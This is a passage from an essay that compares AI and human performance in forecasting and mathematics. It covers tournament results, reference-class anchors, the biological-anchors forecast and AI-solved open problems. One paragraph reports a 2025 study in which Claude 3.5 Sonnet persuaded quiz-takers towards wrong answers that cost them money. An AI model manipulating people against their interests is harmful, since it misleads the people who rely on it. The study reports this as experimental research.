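| the advantage of perfect chess over the best human chess | 85 | 62% |

To use chess, Alexander rounds the handicap of 2.4 pawns up to three. One pawn is worth about as much as the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, so he assumes that the best possible forecaster is ahead of the best team by three times the gap between that team and ordinary professionals. If T is the team's score and k the number of gaps, then

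ceiling = T + k · (T − 35)

The result depends heavily on T. The published track record of the team, Samotsvety, implies a score of about 50, but Alexander describes the page listing that record as something of an advertisement. A reviewer thought 40 was more realistic in messier conditions.

| Number of gaps (k) | Ceiling if the team scores 40 | Ceiling if the team scores 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the second anchor) | 45 | 65 |
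| 2.4 (the handicap so far) | 52 | 86 |
| 3 (the rounded handicap) | 55 | 95 |
| 5 (if perfect chess is five pawns better) | 65 | 125 |

The chess anchor gives a ceiling of about 55 or about 95, depending on which score we believe. Alexander's 85 is close to what we get from a team score of 50 and the unrounded handicap. The 125 in the last row is impossible, so pawns don't convert into forecasting points at a fixed rate.

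A more basic difference between chess and forecasting also undermines the chess anchor. Chess has no luck or hidden information, so the whole gap between a human and perfect play comes from human error. In forecasting, part of the gap to a perfect score comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. Alexander presents the anchors as rough guesses, based partly on quick calculations he made with help from AI.

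The percentages for a market at 50% are averages of much bolder forecasts, though Alexander admits they look disappointing. Suppose an AI takes many questions that the market puts at 50% and correctly gives half of them a 64% chance and the other half 36%. Then 64% of the events that happen come from the first group, so the AI's average forecast for events that happen is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%, the figure for the lowest ceiling. To average 56%, the AI would have to sort the questions into groups at about 67% and 33%, and to average 62%, about 74% and 26%.

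An AI like this could make a lot of money. A contract that costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if an event happens is worth 64 cents when the true chance is 64%, so buying it earns an average profit of 28%. At 74%, the average profit would be 48%. These profits would not last long, because the AI's own bets would soon move the price.

### The latest results

AI forecasting bots usually consist of a general-purpose model and software that guides it through searching for news, breaking up the question and combining several estimates. Metaculus has run tournaments between these bots and its professional forecasters since 2024. In spring 2026, ten professionals answered 99 of the bots' questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. The organisers combined the ten professionals' forecasts into one, and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals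 did not answer.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each season. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
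| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

These scores are based on logarithms. A score of −20 means that the bots gave about 18% less probability than the professionals did to what actually happened, and a score of −0.3 means 0.3% less. The last difference is far too small to be statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the teams are equal. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so either team could have been better at forecasting.

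In spring, nine of the ten professionals individually finished above every bot, and in summer four did. Since the professionals' team and the bots' team were almost level, combining forecasts seems to help the bots more. But it helps only up to a point. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1.

Results are similar in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring, behind two humans. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August bots held first place and half of the top ten in the summer Cup. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who has been working with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans. He now thinks that people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can do a week of his research in half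 an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board.

Results from another test, ForecastBench, are more controversial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them for the first time on questions taken from prediction markets. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions.

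Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed record of people who worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Both facts matter, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the outcome. *Not So Fast* also points out that an AI can do well on market questions by copying the market. The institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, and the market prices it was given.

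Human forecasters can copy market prices too. In a forum post, Dominus (2026) checked whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done better than the market prices they were given. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none had. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their near-tie on these questions is little evidence of how much room there is to improve on the best humans, because each could have come close to its score by repeating the market price.

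In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. It has done worse on conditional questions, such as how a change in policy would affect crime, though the only test he mentions was about a year old. AI has also been weak at forecasting scientific advances. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether particular advances would happen by a given date. None got more than 53% right, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. The best model scored 79% when choosing which of four methods would produce an advance. These were general-purpose models without forecasting software, and the newest, GPT-5.4, is no longer among the strongest.

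So far, the results fit both sides' predictions. Kapoor and Narayanan expected machines to match people and go no further, and machines have only just matched them. Alexander put the best systems at about 31 on his scale in July 2026, improving by 0.9 points a month. At that rate they would reach 42 by July 2027 and 53 by July 2028, above any plausible score for the best human team. They would pass the lowest of his three ceilings around late 2028 and the highest in 2031. We should know fairly soon whether AI stops near the human level, but it may be years before we know which ceiling was closest.

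### What decides how much headroom there is

Chance most directly limits how far a machine can surpass the best humans. A superintelligence guessing the result of a fair coin toss would be right half the time on average, like anyone else. Missing information has the same effect, as in the photograph of the lawn. But it is hard to tell how much of a task is chance, because events also seem random when they depend on facts nobody has looked up. A forecaster who can't read Amharic, for example, might well regard an Ethiopian result as unpredictable.

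People become expert when they get quick, clear feedback on a task that keeps recurring. Sotala cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which lists chess masters, weather forecasters and livestock judges among the professions that perform well, and court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those that perform badly. Intelligence analysts, for example, may never learn whether they were right. Where feedback is poor, people may remain far below the best possible performance. That could leave machines a lot of room to do better, but poor feedback would make it hard for them to learn too. Machines do have one advantage, because a developer can test a forecasting system on thousands of past questions in a day, as long as the model hasn't already seen the answers.

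Self-play lets a machine create its own feedback. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, which would take a person about 1,300 years at ten games a day. Critics of the chess anchor told Alexander that forecasting is much harder for AI because it can't practise like this. He replied that self-play affects how easily machines can improve, but not how far humans are from perfect. He is right, but this also means we can't use an estimate of that gap to predict how soon AI will close it. Forecasters can't replay history, but the Forecasting Research Institute has found a partial substitute in Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

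How much effort people have already put into a task also matters, because the best human score tends to rise as more people try. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 people will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Better training and tools raise the record further. Even so, centuries of serious chess competition left a gap of at least 2.4 pawns. GeoGuessr has existed only since 2013, and organised forecasting contests are not much older, so the best human performance in both may be well below what people could achieve. Alexander suggests that in 2010 most of us would have thought 35 on his scale was near the limit for any forecaster. Then more people took up forecasting, and the best team now scores between 40 and 50.

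## Choosing between comparisons, and how their predictions turned out

Forecasters could predict what AI will be able to do in ten years by starting from the human brain, today's language models or the history of other technologies. These starting points lead to very different predictions, so anyone who uses more than one has to decide how much weight to give each.

In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022) and the posts that followed it, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt asked which anchors to use when thinking about future machine-learning systems. He gave each anchor a numerical weight, because good forecasters usually average over several reference classes, the sets of past cases that a new case might belong to.

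| Anchor | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Current machine learning | 4 | 37% |
| Complex systems | 3 | 28% |
| Thought experiments | 2 | 19% |
| Evolution | 0.5 | 5% |
| The economy | 0.4 | 4% |
| Humans | 0.3 | 3% |
| Corporations | 0.2 | 2% |
| Biological systems | 0.2 | 2% |
| Non-human animals | 0.1 | 1% |

Complex systems, such as ecosystems and markets, have many interacting parts that together produce behaviour none of them has alone. In a thought experiment, people work out what an idealised system would do, such as one that pursues a goal perfectly. Steinhardt was mostly arguing with people who relied almost entirely on either current systems or thought experiments. He thought weighting either one five times as heavily as the other was indefensible, partly because larger systems often gain abilities that smaller ones showed no sign of.

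The low weight on humans is surprising. Suppose a forecaster takes the weights literally and uses them to average the probabilities of some event based on each anchor. If the probability based on the human anchor rose from 10% to 90%, the average would rise by 0.8 × 0.3 / 10.7, or about two percentage points.

Steinhardt had two reasons for this. Humans are a single example, while "current machine learning" covers many systems. People also think about intelligent machines in human terms without trying to, so he expected them to give the human comparison too much weight. If he is right, the comparison influences a forecaster's conclusions by much more than 3%, and assigning it a low weight partly corrects for that.

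A commenter on *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* thought this was backwards, because an AGI is by definition an artificial system that thinks, which puts it in a class with humans "and nearly nothing else". Humans are the only general intelligence anyone has observed, and one close example can be more informative than a thousand distant ones. The commenter also credited the human comparison with some good predictions, such as that networks loosely modelled on the brain would succeed and that AGI would need a long education. Today's models also learn facts, methods and mistakes from an enormous amount of human writing.

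Another commenter objected that neural networks must work in a very unhuman way, because they make mistakes like calling a slightly altered picture of a strawberry a toy poodle. But Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone found in 2019 that people shown such pictures could guess the machine's answer more often than chance, even for some that looked like pure noise. Human and machine vision clearly differ, but probably by less than the objection suggests.

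The best objection to the table is that no single set of weights suits every question. Humans are probably a good guide to which arguments a language model will rate as plausible, but a terrible guide to how many copies of it a company can run. Steinhardt agreed that the right weights depend on the question, but he thought rough numbers would at least expose hidden disagreements.

### An Englishman in Madeira

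In *The Logic of Chance*, the Victorian logician John Venn illustrated a deeper difficulty. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, is deciding whether to go. If his doctor classes him as an Englishman, the chance of harm is 90%, but if the doctor classes him as a consumptive, the chance of benefit is 90%.

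This is the reference-class problem. Everything belongs to many classes, which can lead to different predictions. Records of English consumptives in Madeira would settle which prediction to use for John Smith, but there are no records of AGIs.

Once AI does most of the research needed to build better AI, we should expect steady progress if that research is like other science, but a sudden leap if it is like learning Go. François Chollet's 2017 essay against an "intelligence explosion", a rapid series of improvements in AI, compared this research to systems that already improve themselves. Better robots help to make better robots, empires use conquered land to conquer more, and science builds on earlier science. Chollet thought such systems run into bottlenecks and progress at a roughly constant rate, or follow an S-shaped curve. MIRI's reply used AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing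 about Go to far beyond the best humans in three days.

Both classes are reasonable, because AI research is a science and is also something a machine could practise. But AlphaGo Zero could play a game very quickly and the winner was always clear, whereas an AI researcher often has to run an expensive experiment to find out whether an idea works. Human science, on the other hand, is slow partly for reasons that wouldn't apply to a machine, such as having to train every new scientist from birth.

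Chollet's class is also less uniform than he suggests. An investment that earns 5% a year grows exponentially, doubling about every 14 years. MIRI pointed out that world GDP grows exponentially too, even though the economy is full of bottlenecks. Its guess about AI research falls between the two classes. If AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, MIRI guessed, the field might progress only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

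### An earthworm has neurons too

Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusts most of these comparisons because they start from surface likeness. In "Failure by Analogy" (2008), he discussed people who expected great things of neural networks because the networks were parallel and distributed, like the human brain. He asked why they didn't compare the networks to an earthworm's brain. An earthworm also has a network of neurons, so having one can't explain human intelligence.

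His logic was sound, but the people with high hopes turned out to be right. Within a decade, neural networks were the best method for recognising images and translating text. Their success depended on huge amounts of data and computing power, which were not part of the analogy. The analogy did point to the right kind of machine, so a comparison can help people choose what to try even when it gives them little reason to expect success.

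Others reject the comparison with current systems. In a discussion on LessWrong in late 2023, one participant argued that existing AI provides almost no evidence about AGI because it could not carry out a whole cycle of research by itself: noticing a problem, working out what it needed to learn, learning it, applying the result and going on to the next problem. An opponent cited the 2.2 million new crystals that Google DeepMind had recently discovered with AI. The participant replied that people had chosen the project and would decide which crystals mattered. Trillions of people sifting the output of a program that typed random letters would eventually find an important proof, the participant added, but the program would deserve no credit for it.

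He described a test that would change his mind. An AI writing software would run into an unsolved mathematical problem, recognise it, develop the new theory needed and finish the software. AI systems would have to be able to do this sort of thing in most fields. He did not expect any future version of GPT to pass.

AI has since developed a great deal of new mathematics, often with computer-checked proofs, so the comparison with random letters no longer applies to its work in mathematics. But people still chose most of the problems, and AI agents have done much worse at open-ended research. AI therefore seems close to passing the test in mathematics, but not in most other fields. The 2023 models did turn out to be evidence about later ones, which became capable of original mathematics by building on similar methods.

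The philosopher Cameron Buckner has a different worry. In "Black Boxes, or Unflattering Mirrors?", he warns against judging machines by an idealised picture of human thought. He calls this mistake "anthropofabulation", a word he had coined for a similar bias in animal research. For example, critics often say that a neural network needs millions of pictures to learn what a child learns from a few.

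People do not learn to see from a few examples, as a rough calculation shows. A two-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has spent about 32 million seconds looking at things. People move their eyes about three times a second, so the child has had some 95 million glimpses. AlexNet, the image-recognition network from 2012, trained on 1.2 million photographs about 90 times each, for a total of 108 million views. The child's glimpses are much more repetitive and rarely come with labels, so the child may still be the better learner.

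### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published the best-known forecast based on the human brain, usually called "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, and how fast the amount available to AI developers was growing. Several of her estimates of the requirement started from the computing power of a human brain, and another counted all the computation in animal brains over evolution. Her central date for AGI was in the 2050s.

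Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, finds that much of the forecast has held up very well. As predicted, AI improved mainly because companies built giant data centres, and Cotra was close on how fast spending would rise and chip prices would fall. But according to the review, a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

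The forecast depends on "effective compute", which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently researchers use it. If this grows by a factor of g each year, then

years to AGI = log(effective compute needed / effective compute available) / log(g)

Cotra's forecast implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI later estimated 10.7-fold. The gap in 2020 was about a trillionfold, which would take about 22 years to close at the first rate and about 12 at the second.

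| Growth per year | Years to grow a trillionfold | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 (the forecast) | 21.6 | early 2040s |
| 8.3 (the forecast with only algorithmic progress corrected) | 13.1 | 2033 |
| 10.7 (Epoch AI's figure) | 11.7 | about 2032 |

Cotra's date was later than the one in the first row, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. When another analyst, John Crox, put Epoch AI's figures into an updated version of her model, the result was 2030.

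Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers get the same results with less computation. Cotra assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. At the forecast's rate of growth, a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain would have moved the date by less than two years.

The input that failed also came from a comparison, this one with an earlier AI system. Cotra relied mainly on a study of how much computation it took to match AlexNet at labelling photographs. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard ones.

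Cotra had also lowered the study's figure from 1.7 to 1.3, because she thought researchers would make faster progress on a narrow test than on AGI. That change accounts for about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale, and the choice of AlexNet accounts for the rest. She said she had spent less time on this input than on the others.

Cotra's critics have a mixed record. Yudkowsky thought you couldn't estimate the computation an AGI would need from the computation in a brain, any more than you could estimate a computer's electricity bill from the energy in a person's food. He also expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, nothing that drastic has happened yet, but Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI sooner than Cotra did. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that her elaborate model depended on one or two guesses. He mainly meant the price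 of computing power, but he also mentioned algorithmic progress, which turned out to be the important one.

A much cruder comparison with the brain may turn out to be more accurate. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and wrote of "human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028. Readers disagree about whether he meant intelligent machines or only hardware powerful enough for them. He also predicted that the robots of the 2030s would reason far better than people but see and move only about as well as people do, which resembles the uneven abilities of today's systems.

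### What one forecaster expected by 2030

A year after assigning his weights, Steinhardt (2023) made his own forecast in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* He started from the language models of the time and extended their rate of improvement. He said people more often take the current models and add whatever improvement feels reasonable. For example, one model had recently scored 50% on a set of competition mathematics problems, after a gain of more than 30 points in a year. Someone forecasting in the usual way might predict 60% for the following year, while extending the trend would give 80%.

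His forecasts were for 2030, but several have already come true.

| Forecast for 2030 | Situation by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems | Already true |
| Thinks at 5 times human speed (range 0.5 to 20) | Many models were faster than this by 2025 |
| Its developer can run about 1.5 million copies at human speed | OpenAI could probably run more in 2025 |
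| Runs machine-learning experiments, while people choose them and judge the results | A fair description of much AI research now |
| Works for several human days before it needs help | Models were close to one day early in the year |
| 40% chance that a general-purpose model can assemble a model Ferrari by itself | Undecided |

The number of copies depends on how many hours a day we assume each one runs and how much computing power we include. Epoch AI's 80 million "digital workers" for GPT-5, each thinking for eight hours a day, are equivalent to about 26 million copies running day and night. But this figure is based on all of OpenAI's computing power, whereas Steinhardt included only enough to train one model.

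*What will GPT-2030 look like?* also quotes Metaculus's median forecast of 2028 for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Steinhardt was bolder than most people at the time, but still too cautious about mathematics. His choice of comparison seems to have been good, and his main error was assuming that the trend would not speed up.

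He expected machines to differ from humans in more than speed. He wrote that a model could be superhuman at mathematics, programming and hacking by the time it was as good as people at understanding video. He also thought that robotics would lag, because data from the physical world costs more to collect and evolution has made people good at moving around in it. Both predictions fit today's uneven models well.

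Steinhardt expected reliability to improve gradually, so that a model in 2030 would still need help every few days. A commenter on his forecast predicted that a model able to work reliably for a day on many kinds of task would soon be able to work for weeks, months and then indefinitely, because it would have learned the general skill of keeping a project on course. Models are only now reaching the point where we could tell who is right.

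### The smartest people haven't taken over the world

Chollet also used exceptional people as a comparison when he argued against an intelligence explosion. He said that if brainpower mainly determined what someone could achieve, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world. They don't, so he argued that an AI with a superhuman brain probably wouldn't either.

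The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom MIRI quotes, answered "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" All three solved problems that had defeated everyone else. MIRI's own answer was that the most able humans are still very similar to other humans. John von Neumann did not have a brain a hundred times larger than normal or one that ran a million times faster, so his life is weak evidence about a machine with either advantage.

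Bayes' theorem shows how weak. The odds on a hypothesis after seeing some evidence are

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that a vastly larger and faster mind could transform the world. If it could, we would still expect von Neumann to be brilliant but not take over the world, perhaps with a probability of 95%. If it couldn't, the probability might be 99%. Learning that he was brilliant but did not take over therefore changes the odds from even to 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96 to 1, and the chance falls from 50% to 49%.

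No AI has yet improved itself into a superintelligence, so Chollet's main conclusion has not failed. He was also right that better AI would come from civilisation as a whole. Today's models depend on thousands of engineers, enormous factories and a vast amount of human writing.

Some of his supporting claims have held up poorly, though. He wrote that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920, and that progress would remain roughly linear in the age of AI. In 2017 Yudkowsky largely accepted this description of recent science, but blamed the lack of acceleration on the way people organise research. Mathematics has since sped up enormously. The comparison with exceptional people was misleading here, because machines solved problems that the most able people had failed to solve.

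### Electricity and the internet

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

The essay makes two predictions about specific skills. The first, about forecasting, is the one Alexander called a great test case. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

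*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic's reply, says these predictions have already been falsified or soon will be. That claim is too strong for forecasting, where machines match the best people but don't yet clearly beat them.

The evidence on persuasion is harder to interpret. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had people take an online quiz while a persuader, either another paid participant or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards particular answers. The model was more persuasive, even when it steered people towards wrong answers and so cost them money. This is some evidence against the prediction. But the human persuaders were not trained experts, and the people taking the quiz thought they were choosing the right answers. Each question was also worth only a few cents, and it would be much harder to persuade people to give up their savings.

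It is unclear what would show that either prediction had failed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should compare AI with people who have AI to help them, since people have always used tools. This comparison makes sense for an employer, but if people can use the same AI, they can usually match it by copying its answers. For forecasting, their essay allows people "simple" automated tools, which avoids this problem only if everyone agrees on which tools are simple.

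The critic draws a parallel with chess. For some years after computers overtook the best players, a person working with a program could beat the program alone. Programs then became so strong that a human partner added little. Something similar could happen in forecasting, although a human forecaster, unlike a chess player, may know things that a machine can't look up.

The history of electricity suggests how quickly businesses adopt a new technology. Factories took decades to make good use of electric motors, partly because they had to rearrange the whole building. This history gives no reason to expect a limit on how well a machine can forecast an election. The prediction about forecasting came from a separate assumption, that trained people already perform about as well as possible. If both predictions fail, that will not count against the comparison with electricity, because AI could easily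 surpass people at both tasks and still take decades to spread through the economy.

### Thirty-two of the hundred

Mathematics is the hardest test for all these ways of predicting. The problems are often decades old, many clever people have tried to solve them, and the answers could not have been in the training data. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of results that AI either found or helped people to find. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

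The earlier total was at most 31 problems in 34 years, or slightly under one a year. Thirty-two in six months is 64 a year, about 70 times as fast. This rate can't last long on the same list, because only 68 problems remain and they are probably harder on average. How often papers mention a problem is also an imperfect measure of its importance, but no plausible adjustment to the ranking would remove a 70-fold difference.

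A natural guess from earlier AI systems was that machines would mainly find counterexamples. To disprove a claim about all numbers, a computer only has to find one number that breaks it, and computers are very good at searching. In 1966, for example, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used one to disprove a conjecture that Leonhard Euler had made in the 18th century, by finding that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

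Proving that something is true of every number usually takes an idea, since no search can cover them all. Someone who thought of AI as a faster version of Lander and Parkin's computer would therefore expect it to produce many counterexamples and few general proofs.

There is no sign that AI relies on counterexamples more than people do, contrary to the prediction. djbinder found that, among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. That difference is small and could be due to chance. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found almost the same share in the papers on 372 problems that OpenAI released on 6 October, where 78 of the results, or 21%, were counterexamples.

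OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts cost about the same, OpenAI spent between $1,100 and $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. So these results, unlike the Navier–Stokes proof, don't depend on huge teams of agents.

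Many mathematicians had not expected anything like this. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their responses within days. Tim Santens had thought one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". People with strong feelings were probably more likely to write in, but these experts' sense of what was difficult had misled them about what a machine could soon do.

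Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He found it, along with two papers that used it, in the model's solutions to two problems he considered as far apart as they could be. This gives some support to the commenter who wanted to put more weight on humans, since the model was clearly using human methods, but it was using them on a range of problems that no single mathematician could cover.

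Steinhardt's forecast came closest to predicting this of those discussed here. In 2023 he expected AI to have the greatest effect on work that suited its strengths, needed no slow or expensive experiments, and either divided into manageable parts or had results that a computer could check. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* names mathematics as a field that meets all these conditions, and suggests that by 2030 a model could produce, every few days, ten times what human mathematicians produce in a year. That hasn't happened yet, and OpenAI's model reported no progress on about 3,600 of the problems it tried.
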